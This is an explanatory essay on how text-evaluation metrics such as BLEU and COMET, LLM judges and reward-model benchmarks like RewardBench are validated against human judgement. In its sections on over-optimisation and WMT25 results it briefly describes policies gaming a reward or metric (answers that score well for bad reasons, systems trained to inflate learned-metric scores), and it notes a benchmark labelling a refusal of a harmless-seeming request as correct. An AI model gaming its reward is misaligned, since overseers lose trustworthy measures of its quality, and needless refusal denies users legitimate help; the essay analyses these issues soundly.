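# What the evaluation of generated text teaches about judging reward models

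## What are text-evaluation metrics and reward models?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the automatic production of text, such as translations, summaries, chatbot replies, and weather forecasts written from a table of figures. The term once covered only text generated from structured data, but *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, notes that people now use it for any kind of language production.

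The developers of such a system want to know how good its texts are. Human readers are slow and cost money, so NLG researchers also use metrics, which are programs that score a text or a whole system. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, also use a scoring program, called a reward model. It grades the LLM's answers during training, and training pushes the LLM towards answers with higher grades. Since about 2000, NLG researchers have argued over whether metrics measure quality, whether the texts people like are the ones that help them, and whether a second team would get the same result if it repeated an experiment with human judges. Each of these doubts also applies to reward models and to the benchmarks developers use to compare them.

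### Metrics and references

Most metrics need a reference, which is a text that a human wrote for the same input. For example, a translator puts a French sentence into English, and the metric measures how closely the machine's English resembles the translator's. The two best-known metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the short runs of words that both texts contain. Newer ones compare numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can count as a near match. Researchers have also built learned metrics by training models to predict the ratings that people gave to a collection of texts. Some learned metrics use only the input and the output, without a reference.

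Resemblance to a reference is an unreliable measure of quality. An excellent translation can share few words with the reference, and a summary can repeat most of the reference's wording but get the one important fact wrong. The problem is worse for more open-ended tasks, because a handful of references covers less of the range of good answers.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, describes the basic procedure. Developers collect many prompts with two answers each, and human raters choose the answer they prefer. The developers train the reward model on those choices, then train the language model (the "policy") to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy learns from the raters' choices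 only through the reward model, so it also learns from any mistakes the reward model makes about them.

As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a handbook of the method, explains, the usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. But raters supply choices, not numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, bridges the gap. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

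P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^−1) is about 0.73. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. During training, the developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of those choices' probabilities. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the sum, while a pair ranked incorrectly with the same gap adds 1.31.

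The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, fitting the model also doesn't ensure that 3.2 means the same thing on different prompts. The formula gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such circular preferences among the known difficulties, along with preferences that drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. Developers also tend to reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Meta's Llama 2 team tried adding a margin for strong preferences, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

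A reward model is also useful without any further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In Lambert's example, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the developer keeps the first. A developer can also avoid training a reward model by giving an existing LLM the answers and instructions for judging them. NLG researchers use these LLM judges as metrics and LLM developers use them as sources of reward, sometimes with almost the same prompt.

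### Testing the scorer

Researchers call the evaluation of a metric or reward model meta-evaluation. It compares the scores with another measure of the texts, most obviously people's opinions of them. In a preference evaluation, people rate texts or say which of two they prefer. A task-based evaluation measures what people do or achieve with a text. The two kinds of evaluation can give different results. For example, a patient may find one leaflet more pleasant to read but take the medicine correctly only after reading the other.

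*NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), a retrospective on the field, describes a medical study by Bean and colleagues. LLMs responded well to health queries when the researchers gave them a written scenario directly or had another LLM play the patient. The results were much worse with real people, who often describe their problem in a confused way. Studies of this kind are rare. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2015 count in which about 75% of published NLG systems relied on evaluations of the text by itself, and an informal look at later papers suggested 90% or more. Standard RLHF collects preferences but not task outcomes, so a reward model at best predicts what raters like.

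It also matters whether the scorer has to compare systems or single texts. System-level evaluation compares systems by their average scores over many texts, while segment-level evaluation compares two particular texts. Suppose system X writes the better text on every prompt, but a metric detects this only 60% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, X still wins about 600 comparisons, and if the errors are independent, the metric will almost never rank the wrong system higher. Best-of-N sampling chooses among texts for a single prompt, so there is no averaging across prompts and the scorer is still right only 60% of the time when it compares two texts. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that consistently favor the same kind of text, such as extra credit for length.

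Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure, and reproducibility is how closely a repeated experiment matches the original. Counting the words in a text gives the same result every time but does not measure its quality. A panel of experts might judge the right thing but disagree so much that a second panel reverses the verdict. Reiter treats validity and reproducibility as separate unsolved problems. He argues that many benchmarks do not measure what their makers claim, and that other researchers cannot repeat many of the experiments, partly because the original authors do not help. Developers of reward models most need predictive validity, which means that a high benchmark score predicts a good policy at the end of training.

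### NLG evaluation from 1990 to 2026

Almost none of these evaluation methods existed in 1990, when Reiter received a PhD in NLG. None of the 25 papers at that year's international NLG conference included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. One typical paper argued, without numbers, that its way of combining two kinds of grammar handled long-distance dependencies in a sentence better. By 2000 the conference had 38 papers, and evaluations were a mixture of human ratings, metrics and task-based studies, with no accepted standard. By 2010 reviewers across language processing expected BLEU in a translation paper and ROUGE in a summarisation paper, and human evaluation had become unusual at the largest conferences. NLG researchers still insisted on human evaluation, usually by having people rate texts on a scale or rank them. In 2020 both best-paper awards at the NLG conference went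 to work about evaluation.

LLMs then disrupted the standard methods. Reiter argues that comparing a machine's text with a human reference makes no sense if the machine's text may well be better. Fluency no longer separates good systems from bad ones, so evaluators use LLM judges, or experts who mark specific errors, to find false statements and omissions. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,334 NLG papers from four conferences. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% and automatic metrics stayed near 95%. LLMs read and labelled the papers, but on a sample of 110, their labels for the use of LLM judges and of human evaluation matched those of human annotators at least 90% of the time. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked an LLM judge against human evaluation. BLEU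 and ROUGE remain in use, and most authors add newer metrics alongside them.

### The argument that reward models are metrics

Text-evaluation metrics and reward models both take generated text and output a number that should track human judgement. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that they therefore do the same job, and that the people who build them keep rediscovering each other's problems. Both groups have to decide whose judgements to collect and whether to score texts in pairs or on a scale, and both end up with scorers that respond to irrelevant features.

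For a while, the same program served as both metric and reward. From 2016 on, researchers used reinforcement learning to train translation systems, and later summarisation systems, with word-overlap metrics as the reward. BLEURT, a learned metric from 2020, was tested in the translation field's yearly evaluation of metrics, and another team tried it as a reward in 2021. RLHF came instead from 2017 work on game playing and robotics. When its developers applied it to summarisation in 2020, they checked ROUGE against their preference data but used none of the newer metrics that compare meaning. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation and doesn't evaluate its reward model.

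To measure the separation between research on evaluation metrics, reward models and LLM judges, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, which gave roughly 10,000 citations per field and year. Gehrmann assigned cited papers to fields by words in their titles or abstracts: "metric" for metrics, "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward models, and "judge" for LLM judges. Under 10% of all citations were from one field to another. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other papers on reward models.

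These percentages are less reliable than they look, and Gehrmann writes in the appendix that they "should be interpreted with caution". The list of search words omits "evaluation", because nearly every paper evaluates something, so the count misses any paper that presents a metric as a method of automatic evaluation and never uses the word "metric". The list does include "policy", which picks up reinforcement-learning papers that have nothing to do with reward models. Even metric papers cite their own field only 15–20% of the time on this count, so a cross-field share somewhere under 10% is less striking than it seems. There is also no baseline for how often two neighbouring subfields normally cite each other. For LLM judges, the search found only 8, 25 and 43 papers in the last three years.

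Still, the pattern held when Gehrmann used 100 or 200 papers per year. A second count, which needed no keywords for cited papers, also showed that reward-model papers mostly cite machine-learning conferences, while metric papers spread their citations evenly over several fields. The separation is probably real, but its size is unknown. Two small experiments by Gehrmann, in which specialised metrics performed competitively with much larger LLMs, are more direct evidence on whether the separation does any harm than any citation count.

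### Where the likeness stops

Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but not to merge, partly because metrics and reward models differ in breadth. A metric usually covers one task and often one quality, such as whether a summary is faithful to its article, whereas a reward model may have to score poems, computer code and refusals of dangerous requests. This difference is shrinking because LLM judges let NLG researchers score almost any quality they can describe, and LLM developers increasingly score answers against rubrics, which are lists of narrow criteria much like the old metrics.

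Reward models also depend on the rules of the organisation that trains them. Two companies with different rules about what a chatbot should refuse need reward models that score some responses differently, so no benchmark with a single answer key can be fair to both. Gehrmann takes this as a reason to doubt general-purpose reward-model benchmarks. This doubt is serious for refusals and offensive language, but much weaker for translation accuracy, where both companies would want the same verdict.

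Metrics and reward models also differ in how their scores are used. A metric normally reports on a finished system, but a reward model is the target of training. Training is a search for high scores, and it will turn up answers that score well for bad reasons (over-optimisation). Gehrmann invokes Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This looks like the most important difference, but it is one of degree, because people were optimising for BLEU long before LLMs existed, though much more slowly than a training run does. Reiter, in *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, recalls a senior researcher who agreed that metrics did not mean much but used them anyway, because they made it easy to publish papers and get grants.

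### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a learned score. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and a short program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes training against such checkers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, states that many problems in mathematics, science and coding no longer require a reward model. A check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, adds that a policy can find flaws more easily in a learned approximation. However, the check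 covers only the final answer, so a response that reaches 77 gets the same reward whether its explanation is clear or wrong.

That leaves learned reward models with the tasks that have no answer key, such as Lambert's other example, a request to explain opportunity cost. Their role is smaller than before but not marginal. Lambert writes that reasoning models, which get the most training on checkable problems, "still utilize large amounts of RLHF", and the 2026 review describes a recipe that starts with verifiable rewards and ends with training on preferences or example answers to improve the model's language.

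The line between the two kinds of reward is also less clear than their names suggest. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains an LLM with rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For tasks without a check, it uses a learned reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference, much as a metric would. Science and mathematics questions count as verifiable, but a model still decides whether the answer is right, because this beat a purely rule-based matcher by 2.0% on average. Gehrmann regards such verifiers as doing little more than string matching, which is far easier than judging an essay. But they are still learned scorers and can be wrong.

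## Do metric scores agree with human judgement?

BLEU is the best place to start because researchers have compared its scores with human judgements since it appeared in 2002. Its use also spread from translation to other kinds of text, so the evidence includes tasks it wasn't designed for.

### How BLEU works

BLEU breaks a translation into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each n it calculates a precision, p_n, which is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word or phrase earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so a machine can't get a high score by repeating "the". The formula is

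BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the part in brackets is the geometric mean of the four precisions, so if any one of them is close to zero, it makes the whole score low. BP, the brevity penalty, prevents a machine from scoring highly by printing only a few words that are very likely to be right. BP is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the translation and r is the number in the reference.

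Suppose the reference is "the doctor told her to take the tablets before meals", and three systems produce these translations:

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor told her to take the tablets after meals | 9/10 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 1 | 0.78 |
| take the tablets before meals | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| her doctor said she should take the tablets before eating | 6/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 1 | 0.29 |

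The first translation gives the wrong medical advice but gets the highest score. The second leaves out half the sentence. The third is correct but scores lowest because its wording differs from the reference. If it said "pills" instead of "tablets", it would share no three-word sequence with the reference and its score would fall to zero.

The example is unfair to BLEU in one way, because BLEU was designed for whole test sets. It adds up the n-gram counts over all the sentences before calculating the precisions. A good system won't choose unusual wording every time, and a bad system will make plenty of errors that do change the n-grams. Only a comparison with human judges can show whether BLEU's mistakes on individual sentences cancel out.

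### Early tests against human judges

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared BLEU with human ratings of seven entries in an Arabic-English competition. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had corrected the machine's output for that entry, while the other six came from fully automatic statistical systems of one type. Across all seven, BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and almost none in ratings of fluency. One outlier can greatly change a correlation over seven points, but BLEU also underrated a rule-based system in a second comparison with two statistical ones. Callison-Burch and his colleagues therefore suspected that BLEU was fair only between systems of a similar kind.

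Outside translation, *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics for Automatically Evaluating Natural Language Generation Systems* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) studied computer-generated weather forecasts. The metrics gave some indication of how well the forecasts were worded, but no useful indication of whether the content was good. Even for wording, the evidence was weaker than Reiter and Belz wanted.

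In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova and colleagues (2017) tested a wide range of metrics on systems trained on examples to turn data into sentences. The scores only weakly reflected human ratings of individual outputs, and how well a metric matched them depended on the dataset and the system. The metrics were more reliable for comparing whole systems and for finding cases where a system did badly.

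### BLEU as a surrogate endpoint

By 2017 there were enough of these studies to review together. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter used a method from clinical medicine that selects studies using explicit search terms and inclusion rules. He searched paper titles in the main archive of language-processing research and kept studies that reported a correlation between BLEU and human evaluation over at least five systems or five texts. This gave him 284 correlations from 34 papers.

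The standard for judging metrics comes from medicine. Researchers may test an AIDS drug by measuring the amount of virus in patients' blood, instead of waiting to see whether the patients live longer or better. The amount of virus is a surrogate endpoint, which is worth measuring only if it predicts the outcome that matters, and researchers have to run validation studies to find out whether it does. BLEU is also a surrogate, because it measures word overlap, which nobody wants for its own sake. A reward model's score is a surrogate too.

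The German institute that assesses medical treatments takes a surrogate seriously only if reliable studies show a medium or high correlation with the real outcome. Reiter adopted its thresholds, which class a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and 0 to 0.70 as low.

BLEU mostly passed this test, but only for comparing translation systems. Its correlations for individual translations were poor. For NLG outside translation, they were poor for both systems and individual texts. Giving each paper equal weight, so that a paper with dozens of correlations didn't dominate, made little difference. The poor correlations for individual texts are a problem for using such a metric as a reward, because best-of-N sampling and RLHF both need scores for individual texts.

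The results varied widely even for translation systems. Ten of the papers came from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and metrics. Each measured how well BLEU correlated with human rankings of systems that translated news between German and English.

| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
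| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Only six of these twenty correlations reach 0.70. The figures up to 2013 are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, and the later ones are Pearson correlations, which also use the sizes of the differences. The switch from Spearman to Pearson can't explain the swings, because they are large in both periods.

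Reiter concludes that BLEU's correlation with human judgement depends heavily on the particular systems, texts and human evaluation protocol. Chance probably contributes too. With ten systems and a true correlation of 0.7, observed Pearson correlations anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 would be unsurprising. For English-German, the correlation fell from 0.83 in 2013 to 0.22 in 2014. Whatever the reason for the drop, a researcher who trusted BLEU in 2014 because of the 2013 result would have made a mistake.

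The human evaluations in these studies measured real usefulness only indirectly, because all of them took place in artificial settings, usually with paid subjects, crowdworkers or the researchers as judges. Only one paper, by Belz and Gatt, correlated systems' BLEU scores with people's performance on a task, and all the correlations were low or negative. Reiter suspects that companies with online language services have better evidence, because they can give different users different systems and see which works best. He asks them to publish how well BLEU predicts the results.

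The review therefore supports using BLEU for diagnosis while developing a translation system, to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas", as its inventors put it. It does not support using BLEU on other kinds of text or on individual texts, or as the main evidence in a paper that one system beats another. The review also couldn't determine whether BLEU favours some technologies, as some suspected, because many papers didn't say how their systems worked. Reiter thought this especially worrying as neural networks became dominant.

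### Did learned metrics do better?

Learned metrics should handle paraphrases better. The widely used COMET-22 passes the source, the translation and the reference through a multilingual language model, which turns each into a list of numbers. It then uses these numbers to predict the rating a person would give, based on training with human ratings from earlier WMT competitions. It can therefore treat "told her to take" and "said she should take" as nearly the same. For several years such metrics were clearly ahead. The WMT organisers titled their 2022 results "Stop using BLEU", and learned metrics won again in 2024.

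They lost their lead in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 automatic evaluators on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems per pair. For whole systems, the study used soft pairwise accuracy, which is roughly how often the evaluator and the human annotators agree on which of two systems is better, adjusted for how certain each verdict is. Guessing would give about 0.5, so these figures are not on the same scale as Reiter's correlations.

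The table below shows selected results for 2025 and 2026. chrF is similar to BLEU but counts runs of characters, and spBLEU is BLEU applied to pieces of words. BERTScore matches words by numerical representations of their meaning. COMETKiwi-22 is a version of COMET that needs no reference. The columns for single texts use different measures in the two years, and the language pairs also changed, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

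| Evaluator | 2025, systems | 2025, single texts | 2026, systems | 2026, single texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | not listed | not listed |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
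| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

In 2025, BLEU beat COMET-22 at comparing systems. COMETKiwi-22, a top reference-free metric three years earlier, barely beat a dummy metric that did not use the translation (0.509).

Part of this is because some teams had trained their translation systems to get high scores from the learned metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only the systems unlikely to have had such training, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU stayed at 0.769, so the two were about equal but COMET didn't regain its lead. Trained metrics also tend to do worse on material unlike their training data, and the test texts were longer, deliberately harder and in more languages than in earlier years. The organisers tried a simpler accuracy measure and got almost the same ranking. They call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

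BLEU's good results also depended on good references. For three language pairs, human annotators ranked the professional translators' references only in the middle of the machine translations. BLEU's accuracy was 0.15 lower on these pairs than on the five pairs with the best references, while COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower. Several LLM judges that use no reference did better on the pairs with poor references. This problem will presumably grow as machine translation improves.

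Some translations were so bad that a useful metric should have caught them easily. For example, a few systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, and the automatic filter did not remove them. The organisers tested how well each evaluator identified translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. For English to Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86%, Claude 4 73%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%.

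By 2026 the best LLM judges led on both whole systems and single texts. The 2026 figures in the table come from Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), which reproduces the organisers' results for eight language pairs. Tencent adds its own LLM-based metric, TransRubric, and ranks it first, but its average on the two measures is only 0.002 higher than that of an official entry that used the same underlying model. COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF on single texts and behind it on systems. Using an LLM didn't guarantee a good result. One judge based on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.510 on single texts, well below chrF.

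WMT (2026) also changed the references, announcing that they would come from people correcting machine translations, or from synthetic generation, instead of from translators starting from scratch. A corrected machine translation probably still resembles the output of the system that produced it, which could help or hurt a metric that counts shared wording.

Smaller models can be good judges. The conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists the organisers' findings under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that scores from open LLMs with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree with human judgements of translation systems better than traditional neural metrics do.

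None of this guarantees that metrics will agree with human judgement on new material. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) covers eight models' translations of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel full of cultural allusions. BLEU's ranking of the models barely correlated with the human ranking (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, was below 0.1). For single passages, all four metrics tested correlated extremely weakly with the human scores.

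Metrics agree poorly with people on single texts partly because people also disagree with each other. Tencent asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English. Translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them. On average, an annotator's scores favoured the same translation as the final average in only 54.7% of pairs, even though that average included the annotator's own scores after revision. No metric can come close to perfect agreement with human scores this noisy. *Hy-MT3* reports 59.9% for TransRubric, which was better than seven of the ten annotators.

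### The case for cheap metrics

Translation researchers kept using BLEU throughout the 2010s. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human evaluation. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics meant to agree better with human judgement. At the main conferences, 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper other than the one that introduced them.

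There are decent reasons to keep using BLEU. Once a reference exists, BLEU takes almost no compute and gives the same score every time. A developer comparing fifty versions of a system in a week can't hire annotators for each one. BLEU's scores are also easy to explain, and it has no training data that could make it less reliable for unfamiliar languages. The 2025 results add another reason. Few teams now train their systems to maximise BLEU, so its scores are less likely to be inflated than COMET's.

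These arguments support using BLEU as a quick check during development, but they are much weaker support for treating a small gain as proof of improvement. In WMT's 2020 Japanese-English competition, BLEU put one system 1.1 points ahead of another (on the usual scale of 0 to 100), a gap that most papers would count as an improvement. chrF reversed the order, and the human judges agreed with chrF. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a gap of 0.87 points gives 80% confidence that a difference in BLEU is statistically significant, but that it takes a gap of 3.0 points to give 80% confidence that human annotators would agree and find a significant difference. A one-point gain in BLEU can therefore be statistically significant and still be weak evidence of what readers would think.

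BLEU is repeatable only if the text is processed the same way each time. Marie and colleagues raised one system's score from 25.5 to 27.8 by changing only how they split the text into words and standardised its punctuation. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their own scores with figures copied from earlier papers, and it was often unclear whether the earlier authors had processed the text in the same way. Standard scoring software fixes this, but many authors didn't use it.

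### Old metrics and unchecked judges

Researchers kept using BLEU and ROUGE after LLM judges arrived. Yang and colleagues selected the papers for their survey from 14,171 published between 2020 and 2025. Of the 847 translation papers, 87.4% used BLEU and only 31 used an LLM judge. Dialogue researchers adopted LLM judges much faster, with more than 40% using them in 2025. BLEU and ROUGE also appeared alongside human ratings of almost every quality, without a particular link to any of them. Translation researchers can at least cite BLEU's validation record for comparing systems, but there is much less evidence to support using it to evaluate a chatbot.

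LLM judges need validation too, and many papers skip it. Yang and colleagues found 433 papers with both an LLM judge and a human evaluation, and only 254 of them compared the two. Yang and colleagues describe this as less than 8% of all the papers, which sounds worse than it is because most of those papers didn't use an LLM judge. The other 179 papers are better evidence of the problem, because they had both kinds of judgement and didn't report whether they agreed.

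Among the papers that compared metric scores with human judgement, mean correlations ranged from 0.35 for fluency to 0.71 for overall quality. Only the top of that range reaches Reiter's threshold for a medium correlation. These averages combine very different studies, some with only a few results for a given quality, so they are a rough guide at best.

Yang and colleagues go further and argue that LLM judges and people measure different things. Part of their evidence is that researchers use different metrics alongside LLM judges than alongside human evaluation, with a correlation of 0.007 between the two patterns of use. But this is evidence about researchers' habits, and LLM judges and people could still prefer the same texts. The criteria each is used to rate are better evidence. In dialogue research, human evaluation concentrates on whether a reply is appropriate and natural, while LLM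 judges more often rate helpfulness and harmlessness. Even an LLM judge that rated harmlessness perfectly could therefore fail to replace people who were rating naturalness.

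## What do reward-model benchmarks measure?

Tests of translation metrics compare a metric's scores with human ratings, whereas most reward-model benchmarks are more like multiple-choice exams. Each item has a prompt and two or more answers, one of which the developers have labelled as the best. A reward model's accuracy is the share of items on which it gives that answer the highest score. The meaning of that accuracy depends on how the developers chose the labels, and their methods vary widely, often within the same benchmark.

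### One item from prompt to score

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 items. In one of them, a user gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The prompt comes from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. The developers had several models write five answers each and treated the most common final answer as correct. A small LLM then marked every response against that answer. The developers took one correct response and three incorrect ones, and checked the item by hand because even the best LLMs were unreliable at marking maths.

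In one maths item, the correct response calls the triangle acute and scalene. The other three call it obtuse, and one of them states that 80° is greater than 90°. A reward model scores each response separately, given the prompt, and earns a point if the correct response scores highest by any margin. It earns the point if the correct response gets 2.1 and the others get 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3. If one wrong response gets 2.2 instead, the model earns nothing, even though it still ranked the correct response above the other two. The maths score is the share of points earned over 183 such items, and the overall score is the plain average of six section scores.

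### The two versions of RewardBench

The original RewardBench, from 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models, according to Interconnects' *Evaluations*, the newsletter post that announced it. Until then, developers mostly used the test portions of old preference datasets. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the highest achievable accuracy on those datasets at 60–70%, because the human raters disagreed so often. RewardBench kept some of the old data as one of its five sections and built the other four mostly from existing tests of chatbots and code-writing models. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are instead unpublished questions from real users.

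| Benchmark and section | Items | Why the labelled answer counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | 358 | A stronger model wrote it, or GPT-4 rated it much higher |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 456 | GPT-4 rated it slightly higher, or the other answer fits a subtly different request |
| RewardBench: Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful |
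| RewardBench: Reasoning | 1,431 | It is working code or a correct solution, and the other answer has an error |
| RewardBench: Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Mostly, people preferred it |
| RewardBench 2: Factuality | 475 | Two LLMs agree that it is the accurate one |
| RewardBench 2: Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a constraint |
| RewardBench 2: Math | 183 | It matches the models' majority answer, with a manual check |
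| RewardBench 2: Safety | 450 | It follows a set of rules about refusing, with a manual check |
| RewardBench 2: Focus | 495 | It answers the real prompt, and the others answer altered versions |
| RewardBench 2: Ties | 102 | The developers wrote lists of right and wrong answers |

RewardBench uses pairs of answers, so a model that guesses gets 50%. RewardBench 2 uses one right answer and three wrong ones in every section except Ties, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on the new version, but part of that drop comes from the extra wrong answers. A model that picks the right answer from a pair 80% of the time now has to score it above three wrong answers. If the three comparisons were independent, it would succeed 51% of the time (0.8³). In practice the drop is smaller, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer.

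Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Scores of 5.0 for "red", 4.2 for "green" and 2.0 for "pink" would meet both conditions. The second condition is included because a policy trained on scores that vary widely among right answers would learn to say "red" every time.

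A model's total score also depends on how the sections are averaged. RewardBench gives Prior Sets half the weight of the other sections. A model called ArmoRM scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four new sections and 74.3 on Prior Sets, for a total of 89.0. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the same model at 90.8, which is the average without Prior Sets. Leaving out the section with the most human votes raised the score by nearly two points. In RewardBench 2, the sections have equal weight but unequal size, so one Precise Instruction Following item counts about three times as much as one Focus item. The top model in Malik and colleagues' table, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averages 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5. But Gemini scores 12 points higher on maths and 18 points lower on Focus, so a developer who wanted a scorer for maths would choose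 Gemini despite its lower average.

Scores for LLM judges are less stable than the table suggests. Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, noticed that the public leaderboard ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 23rd, with maths scores of 81.1 and 53.4. The table by Malik and colleagues lists 85.2 for Flash and 89.8 for Pro. They prompted each LLM in two ways, to choose among four answers and to rate each answer alone, and reported the better score. Prompting is the most likely reason that Pro's two scores differ by 36 points on what should be the same items.

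### Three answer keys for one prompt

One prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Suppose answer A gives a short, correct explanation with the emojis, and answer B gives a fuller, better-written one without them. A program that checks for emojis would label A as better. A rule that favors the stronger model's answer would label B as better if that model wrote it. Human voters could choose either, depending on how much they cared about the emojis. On pairs like this, a reward model that always preferred answers like B would score 0% against the program's labels, 100% against the rule's labels and something in between against the voters' labels.

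Malik and colleagues saw this problem and took all four answers to each such prompt from the same model, so their general quality would be similar. They also removed constraints that ruined the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Their label therefore means fairly clearly that the answer obeys the instruction. Wang objects that such strict constraints are rarely useful in practice, yet this section accounts for much of the drop in scores since the first RewardBench.

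Benchmarks also label answers by which model wrote them or by human votes. For 100 of RewardBench's Chat items, the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. The developers checked these pairs by hand, but they started by assuming that the better model had written the better answer. In the PPE benchmark, one half has 16,038 pairs labelled by human votes, and the other half uses questions with known answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests on both halves, along with RewardBench 2 and three other benchmarks.

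Safety labels depend on a rule rather than a fact or a vote. When a user asks for a guide to building a tattoo gun at home, RewardBench 2 counts the refusal as right and the three helpful answers as wrong, and many reasonable people would disagree. The developers left out the most contested categories of request, but one set of labels still can't match every company's rules.

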